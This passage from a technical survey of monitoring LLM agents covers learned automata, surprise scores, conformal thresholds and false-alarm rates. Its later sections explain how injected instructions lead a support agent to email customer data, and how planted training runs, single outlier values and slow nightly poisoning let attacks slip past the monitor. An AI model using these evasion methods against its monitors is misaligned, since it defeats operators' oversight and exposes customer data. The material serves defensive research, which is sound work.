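| the same with one lookup | yes | 0.36 | 1.44 | 0.44 |
| the same with two lookups | yes | 0.67 | 2.53 | 1.97 |
| read, summarise, close | yes | 1.51 | 5.14 | 4.14 |
| (a) read, lookup, summarise, close | yes | 1.43 | 5.14 | 4.14 |
| (b) read, email, close | no | 1.73 | 6.73 | 5.73 |
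| (c) 40 lookups | yes | 2.24 | 2.53 | 60.1 |

The cumulative score puts both (b) and (c) clearly above every harmless run, and does so early. In run (c), the score passes 4.14, the highest value among the harmless runs, at the fourth lookup, when 36 records are still safe. This result depends on the allowance $\kappa$. With $\kappa$ at 3 bits, no lookup would add to the score, and the score for run (c) would stay at zero. An operator with no attacks to test on has to choose $\kappa$ by thinking about which repeated steps would matter.

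Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, used a cumulative score of this kind on agents. The underlying model is a small neural network instead of an automaton. It learns from healthy runs to predict measurements of the next step, such as its wording, its tool and its delay, and the prediction error takes the place of surprise. On a public collection of failed runs, this monitor detected 51% of the failures that had at least nine steps left after the fault began, compared with 17% for a detector that judged each step separately. When three steps or fewer were left, neither detected anything. Only 6.9% of the failures in the collection left nine steps, so the advantage applied to few of them. (The two detectors also differed in how they measured an unusual step, so accumulation may not explain the whole gap.)

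If an injected instruction needs only one email, the detector has a single call in which to catch the attack. The operator therefore needs a check that can flag one call on its own. It can test whether the automaton accepts the call, whether the call satisfies the transition's guard, or whether the highest per-call score in the run exceeds the threshold.

### A threshold from held-out normal runs

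To set a threshold, the operator scores normal runs that the learning algorithm has not seen. The training runs are unsuitable because the model's counts include them, which makes them look more familiar than new runs will. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse a method that works with any score. If there are $n$ held-out runs, a new run gets the value

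$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of held-out runs that score at least as high}}{n + 1}$$

and the detector flags it if $p$ is at most the chosen false alarm rate. The reasoning is short. If the new run is normal and comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ runs. Its chance of being among the top two of 101 is therefore 2/101, or 1.98%. When scores can tie, the chance is at most that. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution or the quality of the model. A bad model has the same false alarm rate as a good one and simply detects less.

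Suppose the support agent's operator collects another 100 runs in the same proportions and wants a false alarm rate of 2%. The detector flags a run if its score is above the second-highest held-out score. The two highest scores both come from runs with the sequence read, summarise, close, so the threshold for average surprise is 1.51 bits. The detector correctly flags (b) and (c) and lets the harmless run (a) through.

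The operator was a little lucky, because if 2% of all runs close the ticket without an email, there is a 40% chance that a new set of 100 runs contains fewer than two of them. In that case the threshold drops to 0.67 bits, and the detector flags run (a) and every run without an email. Both outcomes are consistent with the guarantee, which limits the false alarm rate but does not determine which normal runs cause the alarms.

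The number of held-out runs, $n$, also limits how strict the threshold can be. The smallest possible $p$ is $1/(n+1)$, so a detector set to a false alarm rate of 2% can never raise an alarm with fewer than 49 runs, and one set to a rate of 1 in 1,000 needs at least 999.

Bates and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds only on average over many possible held-out sets, whereas an operator has one set and uses its threshold for every later run. With 100 held-out runs and a target of 2%, there is about a 9% chance that the true false alarm rate exceeds 4% (assuming no ties). With 1,000 held-out runs, this chance is below one in a thousand. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter values whose guarantee holds for a chosen share of operators, say 95%, but these detect fewer anomalies.

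The calculation must use one score per run. A detector that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm, as *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) points out for generated text. With about 120 words or word pieces in a text, a false alarm rate of 1% per text requires a rate near 1 in 10,000 per piece. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 58% of runs with 87 steps would contain at least one. Dubey therefore records the cumulative score's highest value in each healthy run and sets the threshold from these peaks. An operator who uses several scores has to divide the allowed false alarm rate between them, for example 1% for the average and 1% for the cumulative score, because their false alarms can add up.

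### When new runs do not resemble old ones

Everything above assumes that new normal runs come from the same source as the held-out ones. To test what happens when an operator changes the language model but keeps the threshold, Dubey calibrated a monitor on Qwen 2.5 and applied it to Llama 3.1, with the same tasks and tools. The monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs, and its AUROC for telling failed runs from healthy ones was 0.527, hardly better than chance. Recalibrating on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885.

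Acceptance seems to be less affected than surprise scores by a change of model. Cho and colleagues learned automata from one model's runs on three customer-service tasks and replayed the runs of three other models. On average, the automata could follow 96% to 99% of the steps. The models used mostly the same transitions but at different frequencies. An operator who switches models can therefore probably keep the automaton for a while, but needs new held-out runs immediately to reset the surprise threshold. Even when the automaton can follow 99% of steps, a large share of long runs can contain an unknown transition.

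Attacks among the held-out runs usually have high scores, so they also raise the threshold and make the detector miss more attacks, as *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains.

### Why no detection rate follows

The false alarm rate depends only on the scores of normal runs, but the detection rate depends on the scores of attacks, which can't be estimated from the held-out normal runs. With the threshold at 1.51 bits, the detector catches every attack with the sequence of run (b) and none with the sequence of run (d), in which a normal-looking email goes to the attacker. Run (d) has the lowest score, 0.21 bits, so a threshold low enough to flag it would also flag every normal run. If half of the attacks look like (b) and half like (d), the detection rate is 50%, but the attacker controls that mix.

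A monitor with a good AUROC can still detect few failures at a usable threshold, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones with far too many false alarms. On the public collection of failed runs, Dubey's monitor had an AUROC of 0.745. When its threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of healthy runs, it detected 4.8% of the failures, about the same as flagging 5% of all runs at random.

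Staging attacks is worthwhile because it lets the operator measure what fraction of those attacks the detector catches.

### One attack in 10,000 runs

Suppose the support agent handles 10,000 runs a day, one of them is an attack, and the false alarm rate is 2%. The detector would then raise about 200 false alarms a day. Even if it always catches the attack, only about one alarm in 201 is real. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take nearly 17 hours a day.

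Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for computer networks, using Bayes' theorem. If $b$ is the share of runs that are attacks, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{D\,b}{D\,b + F\,(1-b)}$$

When $b$ is tiny, $F$ matters much more than $D$. In the example, reducing the detection rate from 100% to 70% lowers the share of alarms that are real from 0.50% to 0.35%. Keeping the detection rate at 100% and reducing the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.01% raises that share to 50%. Axelsson assumed a small installation with a million log entries a day, 20 of them from intrusions. With a detection rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 58% of the alarms would be real. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only 2% of the alarms would be real even if the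 detection rate were 100%.

Axelsson knew of no experiments in computer security on how many false alarms people will tolerate. Studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most had stopped trusting a device by the time half of its alarms were false. When only one alarm in 201 is real, the proportion of false alarms is far higher than that.

The result depends on the assumption of one attack a day. If an injected instruction on a popular web page reached 50 runs in one day and the detector caught them all, a fifth of the alarms would be real. False alarms can also repeat. All 200 of the support agent's could have the same sequence (read, summarise, close), and somebody could check its cause once instead of 200 times. This would help less with an agent whose work is more varied, such as SWE-agent, because most of its runs have a unique sequence.

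It also takes many runs to show that a false alarm rate is low enough. If a check raises no false alarms in $N$ normal runs, we can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about $3/N$. One of Dubey's checks, which tests whether tool results have a format that the tool can return, flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs. At that confidence level, its false alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.16%, or 16 false alarms a day at 10,000 runs a day. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 normal runs without a false alarm.

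Operators who review a whole day's runs together can directly limit the share of alarms that are false. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which adjusts the threshold to the number of runs tested, keeps the expected share of normal runs among the flagged ones below a chosen limit. This also requires many held-out runs. With a limit of 10%, flagging a single attack among 10,000 runs requires a $p$ of at most 0.1/10,000, or 1 in 100,000, which is impossible with fewer than 99,999 held-out runs.

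### Predicting failure from labelled runs

The best published scores for automata on agent traces are for predicting whether a run will fail, which is a different task from anomaly detection. Cho and colleagues tested this on nine datasets of runs labelled as successes or failures. Whether the automaton accepted a run predicted failure about as well as chance (AUROC of about 0.50), because failed and successful runs both use known transitions.

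They then gave a classifier features of each run, which included the number of visits, the message length and the share of errors for every state of the automaton. Five more features were based on surprise: the average, the maximum, the change between the two halves of the run, the lowest transition probability and the share of very surprising steps. On unseen runs, the classifier reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.94. It reached 0.89 on ATBench, the only dataset with safety labels.

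These numbers are weak evidence of how well a detector that learns from normal runs alone would perform, because the classifier learned from labelled outcomes which features go with failure. Without labels, it can be unclear whether a high value of a feature suggests failure or success. Failed runs of SWE-agent contained about twice as many loops as successful ones, but on the website tasks of WebArena the successful runs looped more. A detector that treats many loops as a bad sign would do well on the SWE-agent runs and worse than chance on the WebArena runs.

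The results also do not show that surprise alone is enough. When Cho and colleagues scored runs only by the surprise of their transitions, the AUROC was 0.452 for SWE-agent, slightly worse than chance, and 0.719 for SWE-smith. They also tested a score that needed no labels and combined rejected steps, unusual numbers of visits, an unusual last state, loops and length. It did better on SWE-agent (0.747) but worse on SWE-smith (0.653). Those last two figures are probably the fairest guide to how well a detector can find failures without labels.

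Failure is also different from malice. A run can fail because the bug was too hard, and an agent that obeys an injected instruction can complete the user's task perfectly while it copies the customer database. A model trained to predict failure should classify that second run as a success.

### An early monitor

Cho and colleagues also tested whether a simple monitor could stop failing runs early. Its main rule doesn't use surprise. It fires when the cycle rate, a measure of how much the run goes round in loops, exceeds 0.778 and the run has visited a minimum number of different states. On SWE-agent it fired on average after 32% of the run. Of the runs it flagged, 85.9% failed (the precision), and it flagged 95.5% of all failing runs (the recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, is

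$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.859 \times 0.955}{0.859 + 0.955} \approx 0.904$$

That result is less impressive than it looks because 84.3% of the test runs failed, so flagging every run would have given an F1 of 0.914. Cho and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the ranking of runs is a better measure, because a monitor is meant to warn early. After a quarter of the run, their features had an AUROC of 0.66.

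At the published rates, 843 of every 1,000 runs fail and 157 succeed. The monitor flags 805 of the failing runs, which make up 85.9% of its alarms, so it also flags about 132 successful runs. Stopping every flagged run would therefore stop 84% of the runs that were going to succeed. On the other three datasets, the failure rate among flagged runs was 1.27, 1.00 and 0.95 times the rate among all runs, so only the airline support agent benefited substantially from the monitor.

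A stricter threshold is more useful. With the cycle-rate threshold at 0.957, every run the monitor flagged failed, though it found only 11.3% of the failures. Cho and colleagues recommend this setting for automatic intervention and a threshold of 0.750 for alerting a person. The lower threshold finds 85.2% of failures, but it would alert that person to about five in every six runs.

### Blocking, alerting and reviewing

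The right response to an alarm depends on whether the harm can be undone, how reliable the verdict is and when it becomes available. The automaton is fast enough to check calls as they happen. Cho and colleagues replay a whole run through it in about 0.006 milliseconds.

Blocking makes sense when a call is irreversible and the evidence against it concerns that call itself. In run (b), the gateway can block the email because no email ever directly followed a read. In run (d), only the guard on the recipient gives a reason to block. Each false block stops the agent from completing a task, so blocking needs a much lower false alarm rate than review. At 10,000 runs a day, a 2% rate would leave 200 customers with stuck tickets.

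An alert is suitable when evidence builds up gradually and the run can be paused. When the cumulative score of run (c) passes its threshold at the fourth lookup, the software can pause the agent and ask a person whether the customer really has that many accounts. If there are too many alerts, another language model can check them first. Dubey tested one such judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on labelled agent failures. It detected 55% of them and raised false alarms in 5% of the other cases. If it did equally well on attacks and its mistakes were independent of the detector's, it would reduce the 200 false alarms a day to about 10 but discard the one real attack nearly half the time. Its mistakes do seem to differ from the monitor's. The judge caught every run in which the agent drifted from its goal but only 18% of those with corrupted content, while the monitor caught all the runs with corrupted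 content.

Software can also return a flagged run to an earlier step instead of stopping it. Dubey restarted each flagged run from the last step at which the agent had gathered facts. This repaired 45% of the failures, compared with 16% when the agent just tried again, and raised the share of successful tasks from 52% to 73%. This works for mistakes, but after an injection it could make things worse, because the agent would reread the ticket containing the injected instruction, and restarting can't undo an email that was already sent.

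Average surprise should be checked in a review after the run, because it is final only when the run has ended. Oddities that do no lasting harm can also wait for this review. For example, a ticket closed without a reply has a surprise of 5.14 bits at its last step, but anybody can reopen it. The review doesn't need a threshold. If the reviewers have time for 20 runs a day, they can take the 20 with the highest scores. In the support agent's case, they would reach both (b) and (c) before the 200 runs without an email. On a real system, harmless runs of a new kind could take some of those 20 places.

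## When malicious runs are among the training examples

The support agent's operator assumed that all 100 traces were normal. Suppose instead that a few of them are copies of run (b), in which an injected instruction makes the agent email customer data straight after reading the ticket. The learning algorithm has no information marking these runs as malicious, so it counts the step from read to email like any other. The effect of this contamination depends on how the runs got into the log, how many there are and which part of the detector uses them.

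### How unwanted runs get into the log

Some attacks succeed unnoticed while the training runs are being recorded. With a customer support agent, for example, the customer gets an answer, the ticket closes, and the system logs the run with all the others. The attacker wanted the data and may not know that a detector exists.

Other runs enter the log because an attacker wants to change the profile. Dang describes an attacker who feeds the agent misleading inputs during the recording period until the profile permits a certain sequence or the text guard is wide enough. These runs can be harmless in themselves, in which case deleting every harmful run from the log would not remove them. For example, anyone can file a ticket asking for an immediate confirmation by email. If the agent complies, it emails the customer directly after reading the ticket, and no reviewer would object. But the profile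 now contains the step from read to email, which the attacker can later use to send data elsewhere.

Several planted runs can also supply different parts of an attack. Suppose one ticket produces the run read, lookup, email, close, and another produces read, summarise, email, lookup, summarise, email, close. Each run is harmless on its own. From them, a directly-follows automaton learns that an email may follow a lookup and that a lookup may follow an email. It then accepts a run that alternates lookups and emails forty times, mailing out the customer database record by record. A detector that checks windows of three actions would reject that run, because neither planted run contains lookup, email, lookup.

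An agent's own bad habits can contaminate the training runs without any attacker. If the agent copies card numbers into every summary, the contamination rate is 100%, and a method that looks for rare behaviour will miss the habit. Comparing the agent with similar agents may not help either. If most of them share a bad habit, or have joined the same attack, the few that behave properly will look unusual. To detect such habits, the operator needs a standard from outside the log, such as a written rule.

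### A few attacks among 100 traces

We can add $k$ copies of the attack (read, email, close) to the 100 traces and learn the directly-follows automaton again. Without pruning, it accepts the attack for any $k \geq 1$. The table shows how the surprise scores of the attack and of the rarest harmless run (read, summarise, close) change with $k$, again with add-one smoothing.

| Copies of the attack | Attack, average | Harmless run, average | Attack, largest step | Harmless run, largest step |
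|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 1.51 | 6.73 | 5.14 |
| 1 | 1.49 | 1.51 | 5.74 | 5.14 |
| 2 | 1.34 | 1.51 | 5.17 | 5.14 |
| 3 | 1.24 | 1.52 | 4.77 | 5.14 |

One copy of the attack in the training data raises the probability of the step from read to email from 1/106 to 2/107, which lowers its surprise by almost one bit. The attack's average surprise then falls just below the harmless run's, and the threshold of 1.51 bits that the operator set earlier from held-out runs no longer flags it. With three copies, the attack's largest single surprise is also below the harmless run's, so no threshold on either score can flag the attack without flagging the harmless run too.

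Malicious runs distort the surprise score less in a larger log. With 1,000 traces in the same proportions and one copy of the attack, the attack averages 2.25 bits of surprise and the harmless run 1.57. It takes 13 copies for the attack to score lower than the harmless run. The surprise score depends on how common the attack is relative to rare harmless behaviour, whereas the unpruned automaton accepts the attack after training on a single copy, however large the log.

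### What pruning costs

One remedy is to delete rare transitions from the automaton. Cho and colleagues drop those that occurred exactly once. This removes the step from read to email if the training runs contain one copy of the attack, but not if they contain two. A higher threshold also deletes harmless steps.

| Transitions the learner keeps | Copies the attack needs to survive | Normal runs flagged |
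|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0% |
| Those seen at least twice | 2 | 0% |
| Those seen at least 3 times | 3 | 2% |
| Those seen at least 9 times | 9 | 10% |

The third row loses the step from summarise to close, which two harmless runs used. The fourth also loses the step from one lookup to the next. Each increase requires the attacker to submit only a few more tickets, while the operator gets the false alarms for as long as the profile is in use.

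If the learner counts every occurrence of a step, a single run of read, email, read, email, read, email, close supplies the forbidden step from read to email three times. Counting the runs that contain the step is safer. Counting the different customers whose runs contain it is safer still, because thirty tickets from one account then count once. An attacker can still get around this, but has to open several accounts to do so.

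Dang prunes states instead of single transitions. Each state consists of a tool and up to three calls before it, and the profiler deletes any state that the training runs left fewer than three times. It also deletes the transitions into and out of that state, then repeats the check until nothing changes. Anyone who copies this rule has to treat the ends of runs separately, because a run never leaves its last state. Otherwise, the rule would delete the support agent's final states, then the states before them, and eventually everything except the start.

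If we exempt final states from pruning, Dang's rule does better on the example than counting transitions. With one or two copies of the attack, it deletes the state for an email after a read. It keeps the harmless run without an email, because 62 runs left the state for a summary after a read. But if the attacker's run ends after the email, the state for that email is final, so even a single copy of the attack survives pruning.

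In Dang's tests on a larger agent, with 400 training traces and a threshold of three, the firewall made 2 of 100 normal test tasks fail. Most of the calls it blocked belonged to rare sequences. The failure rate rose to 3.2% when states distinguished the last four calls instead of three, and to 7.1% when they distinguished the last five. The longer histories split the same observations among more states, so more legitimate steps fell below the threshold.

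A count threshold is more useful when it depends on the damage a call can do. Suppose the operator requires ten training runs for any step that ends in an email but only one for a step that ends in closing a ticket. The automaton then keeps the harmless step from summarise to close and rejects the step from read to email until the attacker has planted ten runs. It causes no new false alarms on the 100 traces, since 98 of them support the usual step from summarise to email. The only extra work is deciding which of the five tools are dangerous.

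### Larger logs contain more attacks

If 0.1% of all runs are attacks, a set of 100 traces has about a 10% chance of containing at least one. For 5,000 traces, the chance is $1 - 0.999^{5000}$, or 99.3%. A builder who collects more runs to learn rare harmless behaviour will therefore also collect more attacks.

The formula for the number of traces, which gave 693 for SWE-agent, applies equally to harmless and malicious transitions. With 693 runs, the learner has a less than 0.1% chance of missing a given transition that occurs in 1% of runs. If an attack occurs in only 0.1% of runs, there is still an even chance that the 693 runs include it.

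A fixed pruning threshold is less likely to remove a malicious step as the log grows. Suppose 0.1% of runs are attacks that all use the same unusual step, and the learner keeps every step that appears in at least three runs. The malicious step has a 1.4% chance of surviving in a log of 500 traces and an 88% chance in a log of 5,000. This complicates Dang's advice to collect about ten times as many traces before blocking calls. In Dang's tests, using 5,000 traces reduced the share of normal tasks that failed from 2.0% to 0.2%, but Dang assumed those traces contained no attacks.

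The operator can raise the threshold in proportion to the size of the log, from three runs in 500 to 30 in 5,000. This will almost certainly filter out the attacks, but also any harmless behaviour that occurs in much less than 0.6% of runs. Learning such rare harmless behaviour was the reason for collecting more traces.

### One bad example can disable a guard

Guards on arguments are even easier to contaminate than transitions. The guard that blocked run (d) allowed emails only to the customer who opened the ticket, because all 98 training emails went to that customer. If one training run had sent an email to somebody else, the set of allowed values would have been {yes, no}, and the guard would have accepted every recipient. Pruning transitions wouldn't have helped, because the malicious email would have used the common transition from summarise to email. A handwritten rule would not have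 this weakness.

A numeric guard depends on the smallest and largest training values. If the agent requested 1 to 20 records in normal lookups and 500 in one planted lookup, Dang's guard accepts anything up to 525. The text guard's radius depends on the training text farthest from its centre, so one unusual text can widen it. In the earlier example, texts at 0, 20 and 40 degrees gave a guard that accepted everything within 27 degrees of its centre. Adding one text at 90 degrees moves the centre from 20 to 36 degrees and widens the guard to 57 degrees on either side.

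Robust statistics deals with this problem by using estimates that a few extreme values can't move far. Statisticians describe such estimates by their breakdown point, the share of the data that somebody must replace to push the estimate as far as they like. That takes only one value for a maximum, but half the data for a median. A guard needs an upper limit, which a median doesn't provide, so the operator might ignore the two highest values and use the third-highest as the limit. Up to two planted values then have little effect. If the log was clean after all, the guard is too strict and, as with pruning, rejects some good runs. With 46 lookups, the chance that the next normal value exceeds the limit rises from 1/47 to 3/47, or from about 2% to 6%, before any safety margin.

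### Why the log cannot be split into normal and malicious parts

With two copies of the attack in the log, the step from read to email occurs twice, as does the harmless step from summarise to close. A rule based only on these two counts must keep both steps or delete both. More data or a better statistical method would not remove this difficulty, even if the log were unlimited.

A contaminated log is a mixture. If $P_0$ is the distribution of normal runs, $P_1$ that of attacks and $\pi$ the share of attacks, the log follows the distribution

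$$P = (1-\pi)\,P_0 + \pi\,P_1$$

The operator can estimate $P$ as accurately as the size of the log allows, but many combinations of $\pi$, $P_0$ and $P_1$ produce the same $P$. For example, if 1% of runs send an email straight after the read, those runs could be attacks, or they could be normal runs handling tickets that need an immediate email.

A separate sample of clean runs reveals $P_0$, but not the share of attacks in the live log. Suppose the four normal sequences have their usual proportions of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2% in the clean runs. In the live log, they make up 59.4%, 29.7%, 7.92% and 1.98%, and the remaining 1% is read, email, close. It could be that 1% of the live runs are attacks and all of them look like run (b). It could also be that 2% are attacks, and half of these look like run (b) while the other half follow the normal sequences, as run (d) does, in the normal proportions.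 The log would be the same in either case. The share of attacks could be even larger, as long as the additional attacks also followed the normal sequences in the normal proportions.

The clean sample gives only a lower limit for the share of attacks. For every sequence $s$, the log must contain at least the normal part, so $P(s) \ge (1-\pi)P_0(s)$, and therefore

$$\pi \;\ge\; 1 - \min_s \frac{P(s)}{P_0(s)}$$

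Here the ratio is 0.99 for all four normal sequences, and the limit is 1%. In 2010, Gilles Blanchard, Gyemin Lee and Clayton Scott showed that a clean sample and a mixed one determine the share of anomalies only under the assumption that the anomalies do not partly follow the normal distribution. This assumption is false for the support agent because of run (d). A method for cleaning the log must make its own assumption, such as that attacks are rarer than anything harmless, that they come in bursts, or that a person can recognise them.

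### Learning theory with false examples

Gold's model of learning from examples assumes that every example belongs to the target language. Researchers have studied versions with false examples since the 1980s. In the most common version, an adversary may insert a finite number of sequences from outside the language but must still show every sequence in it. *Generation from Noisy Examples* (Raman and Raman, 2025) traces this version through several decades of work.

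A single false example can make a learnable class unlearnable. When the software allowed at most five lookups, a learner could find the true limit by guessing the largest number seen so far. But suppose runs with up to four lookups recur forever in the log and a run with five appears once. If the true limit is five, the log has no false examples, because Gold's rules require each permitted run to appear only at least once. If the limit is four, the run with five lookups is a false example. The learner sees the same log in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

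*Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the learner can't even narrow down the possibilities. An agent may do anything except one forbidden sequence. If all the examples are clean, a learner can find that sequence by elimination. But if one example may be false, a log that lists every possible sequence once is consistent with any of them being the forbidden one.

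The same paper also considers pairs of runs in which one run is permitted and the other isn't, but the learner isn't told which is which. In the example, every correct pair contains the forbidden sequence, so the learner can count how many pairs lack each sequence. For the forbidden sequence, this number stops growing once the false pairs have run out, and for every other sequence it grows forever. The method works for any finite number of false pairs, even if the learner doesn't know the number. An operator could get such pairs by asking reviewers to compare runs, though a reviewer who can tell that only one of two runs is permitted can probably also say which one. The number of false pairs must be finite, but in a real log attacks may well keep arriving. Li and colleagues prove that if false pairs keep arriving without limit, even at a rate that falls towards zero, no learner can reliably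 distinguish any two hypotheses.

The results are more encouraging for generation in the limit, where the learner only has to produce new members of the language. Raman and Raman showed that this remains possible for every countable collection of infinite languages, which includes the infinite regular languages, when the number of false examples is finite. In a long enough log, all the false examples lie in the first half, so a generator that uses only the second half eventually works with clean data. However, Raman and Raman also describe a countable collection for which, if even one example may be false, no fixed number of examples is enough for every language in the collection.

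Generation tolerates false examples less well when the collection is uncountable. According to Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, for every number $i$ there is a collection that tolerates $i$ false examples but not $i+1$. Another collection tolerates any number of false examples, but only if the generator knows the number in advance. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit*, considered the case where the number of examples the generator needs must not depend on their order. In that case, the first false example reduces the set of collections for which generation is possible, and further ones make no difference. Finite automata form a countable collection, so these results matter less to a detector than the question of attacks that never stop.

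*Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) shows that generation is possible for all countable collections if the share of false examples tends to zero, but fails for some collections if the share stays constant. The method ranks the candidate languages and moves a candidate down each time too many examples lie outside it. A wrong candidate may pass this check at some moments and fail at others, so a single check is not enough to judge it. But the true language eventually stops failing, while every bad candidate keeps failing and moving down the ranking.

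If a constant 0.1% of the examples are false, the method still works for any collection of up to 1,000 languages. Roughly, each remaining candidate language excludes at most 0.1% of the examples. Even 999 candidates together exclude at most 99.9%, so some examples belong to all of them, and the generator can safely produce runs that do too. A detector could likewise accept only runs that belong to all candidates, but nothing would then limit its false alarms. Mehrotra and colleagues also studied generators that must cover a substantial part of the language, which is closer to what a detector has to do. If false examples keep arriving, however rare they become, not every countable collection allows such coverage unless the adversary's choice of example order is restricted.

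*Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* (Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju, 2026) drops the assumption that the examples come from a language in the collection. Its learner looks for the language that excludes the smallest share of the distribution behind the examples. If some language in the collection achieves the smallest possible share, the learner's error falls almost exponentially with the number of examples. This is the wrong aim for a detector, because a language that includes the attacks excludes less than one that leaves them out, and the language of all possible sequences excludes nothing. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju point out that positive examples contain no evidence against the unnecessary part of a language.

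The learner excludes the attacks only if no candidate in the collection allows both the attacks and the normal runs. Suppose there are just two candidates, one that allows an email only after a summary and one that allows it only directly after a read. If 1% of the runs in the log are attacks, the first candidate excludes that 1%, and the second excludes nearly everything else. The learner picks the first, so the attacks have no effect. This protection exists only because the developer left out the obvious third candidate, which allows an email in either case.

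### Cleaning the log with mixture models and votes

In 2000, Eleazar Eskin proposed cleaning a log by modelling it as a mixture of two distributions. Each run comes either from a normal distribution, which the method learns from the log, or, with a small probability $\lambda$, from an anomalous one. The simplest anomalous distribution makes all symbols equally likely. The method starts by treating every run as normal, then reclassifies a run as anomalous if this makes the whole log sufficiently more probable. Eskin applied the method to Unix system calls. The method assumes that attacks are rare and that the normal model fits them badly.

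The second assumption already causes trouble on the support agent. With one copy of the attack in the training examples, removing it improves the fit of the (unsmoothed) transition probabilities to the remaining runs by 8.1 bits. But the anomalous distribution gives each of the run's four steps a probability of 1/6, which subtracts 10.3 bits, and with $\lambda$ at 1% the move subtracts another 6.6. The attack therefore stays among the normal runs. The operator can catch a single copy with a stricter rule, because removing a harmless run without an email gains only 6.8 bits. With two copies, removing one of the attacks gains only 6.1 bits, so a rule strict enough to remove them would remove those harmless runs first.

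In 2008, Gabriela Cretu and colleagues proposed cleaning the training data by a vote. They cut the data into short periods, learned a small model from each, and removed the data that too many of these models classified as abnormal. This assumes that an attack is confined to a few periods while normal behaviour appears in most. In their tests on network traffic, cleaning the data this way produced better detectors.

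If we divide the support agent's log into ten days with about ten runs each and learn one model per day, thirty attacks on one afternoon affect only one of the ten models. Keeping only the transitions that appear in at least two models then removes the attack, even though the attack is far more frequent than some normal behaviour. The transitions in the two harmless runs without an email are kept if those runs happened on different days, which has a probability of about 90%. This is clearly better than counting runs, but it doesn't remove an attack that is repeated in one ticket every day, or bad behaviour that the agent itself repeats daily, because both appear in all ten models.

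The vote can't be much stricter than that. If a transition had to appear in a majority of the ten models, even a second lookup might be rejected, because the eight runs that contain one would fall on five or six different days on average. Training each model on a longer period would put more rare harmless behaviour into each one, but would leave fewer models to vote.

Cretu and colleagues also suggested comparing models from different sites, since an attack aimed at one site should be missing from the others' models. Companies that run the same agent software for similar tasks could do this by exchanging lists of transitions, without sharing customer data. The comparison would not help against an injection on a popular web page that all their agents read.

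### Recording in a clean environment and reviewing rare steps

Dang advises learning the first profile from runs in an isolated test environment, using prepared requests that contain no attacks, rather than from live traffic. This keeps both unnoticed and planted attacks out of the training examples, provided that nothing in the environment, including the web pages the agent reads, comes from outsiders. The examples will still contain any unwanted habits, because the agent behaves the same way in the test environment.

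However, prepared requests only cover the cases their author thought of. If nobody writes a test ticket that needs no reply, the profile lacks the transition from summarise to close, and the detector flags 2% of normal runs. The transition frequencies will also be wrong, so the surprise scores are unreliable. The operator can combine the two sources by taking the permitted transitions from the test environment and only their frequencies from the live log. Malicious runs in the live log can then distort the frequency of a permitted transition, but can't add a new one.

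A person should review any transition that occurs in the live log but not in the test runs. This is much less work than reviewing runs, because a directly-follows automaton has few transitions. In the contaminated log of the support agent, only three transitions occur fewer than ten times: from read to email, from summarise to close, and from one lookup to the next. Even SWE-agent has only about 51 transitions. Longer histories mean more work. One of Dang's profiles, for an agent with 15 tools, has 620 transitions, which would take more than ten hours to review at a minute each.

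The reviewer must judge the step as well as the runs that contain it. A planted run can be harmless, so finding nothing wrong in it is not enough reason to permit the step. The reviewer should consider whether the agent ought to be able to take that step whatever the ticket contains. The answer is probably yes for the step from summarise to close, since anyone can reopen a ticket, and probably no for an email straight after a read. If immediate confirmations turn out to be useful, the operator can permit them with a guard that requires a fixed text and the customer's own address.

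### Slow poisoning

A detector that keeps learning gives an attacker repeated chances to move the boundary between normal and anomalous in small steps. Marius Kloft and Pavel Laskov analysed this around 2010 for a simple detector that represents normal data by their average and flags anything too far from it. The attacker adds points just inside the boundary, and the detector accepts them and includes them in the next average.

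How far an attacker can shift the detector's average depends on whether the detector discards old data. If it keeps all its data, each new point moves the average less than the last, and the effort required grows very quickly with the distance. If it discards old data, the attacker can make steady progress. Kloft and Laskov also found that the total shift has an upper limit when the attacker controls a small enough share of the data, so an operator can gain some protection by limiting how much any one source contributes to training.

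These results don't carry over directly to an automaton's transitions, which are either present or absent, but they are more relevant to guards. For example, suppose a numeric guard allows values up to 5% above the largest in its training data, and an operator retrains it every night on all the calls it accepted. An attacker who uses the full margin each day can raise the limit from 20 records to 500 in 66 days, since $1.05^{66}$ is about 25 (ignoring rounding to whole records). No single value would look suspicious. A fixed upper limit, set at the start, prevents this.

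### No direct tests on agent traces

No published experiment seems to have added attacks to an AI agent's training traces and measured how much worse the learned automaton becomes. Dang assumes a verified clean corpus and explicitly leaves poisoning out of scope. Cho and colleagues train on both failed and successful runs, but they don't plant attacks among them. The methods of Eskin and of Cretu and colleagues were developed for system calls and network traffic, where logs contain far more events than most agents produce, so it isn't clear how well these methods would work with a few hundred runs.

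An operator can test on a small scale how many copies of an attack the training log must contain before the learned profile accepts it. The operator stages a few attacks, which are also useful for other testing, then adds one copy of an attack to the log, then two, then five, relearning the profile each time and checking whether it still rejects the attack. The same procedure with rare harmless runs shows how many copies of them the log needs before the profile accepts them. A directly-follows automaton takes a fraction of a second to learn, so the operator can run hundreds of these trials in a few minutes.

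## How well the detectors have done in tests on agents

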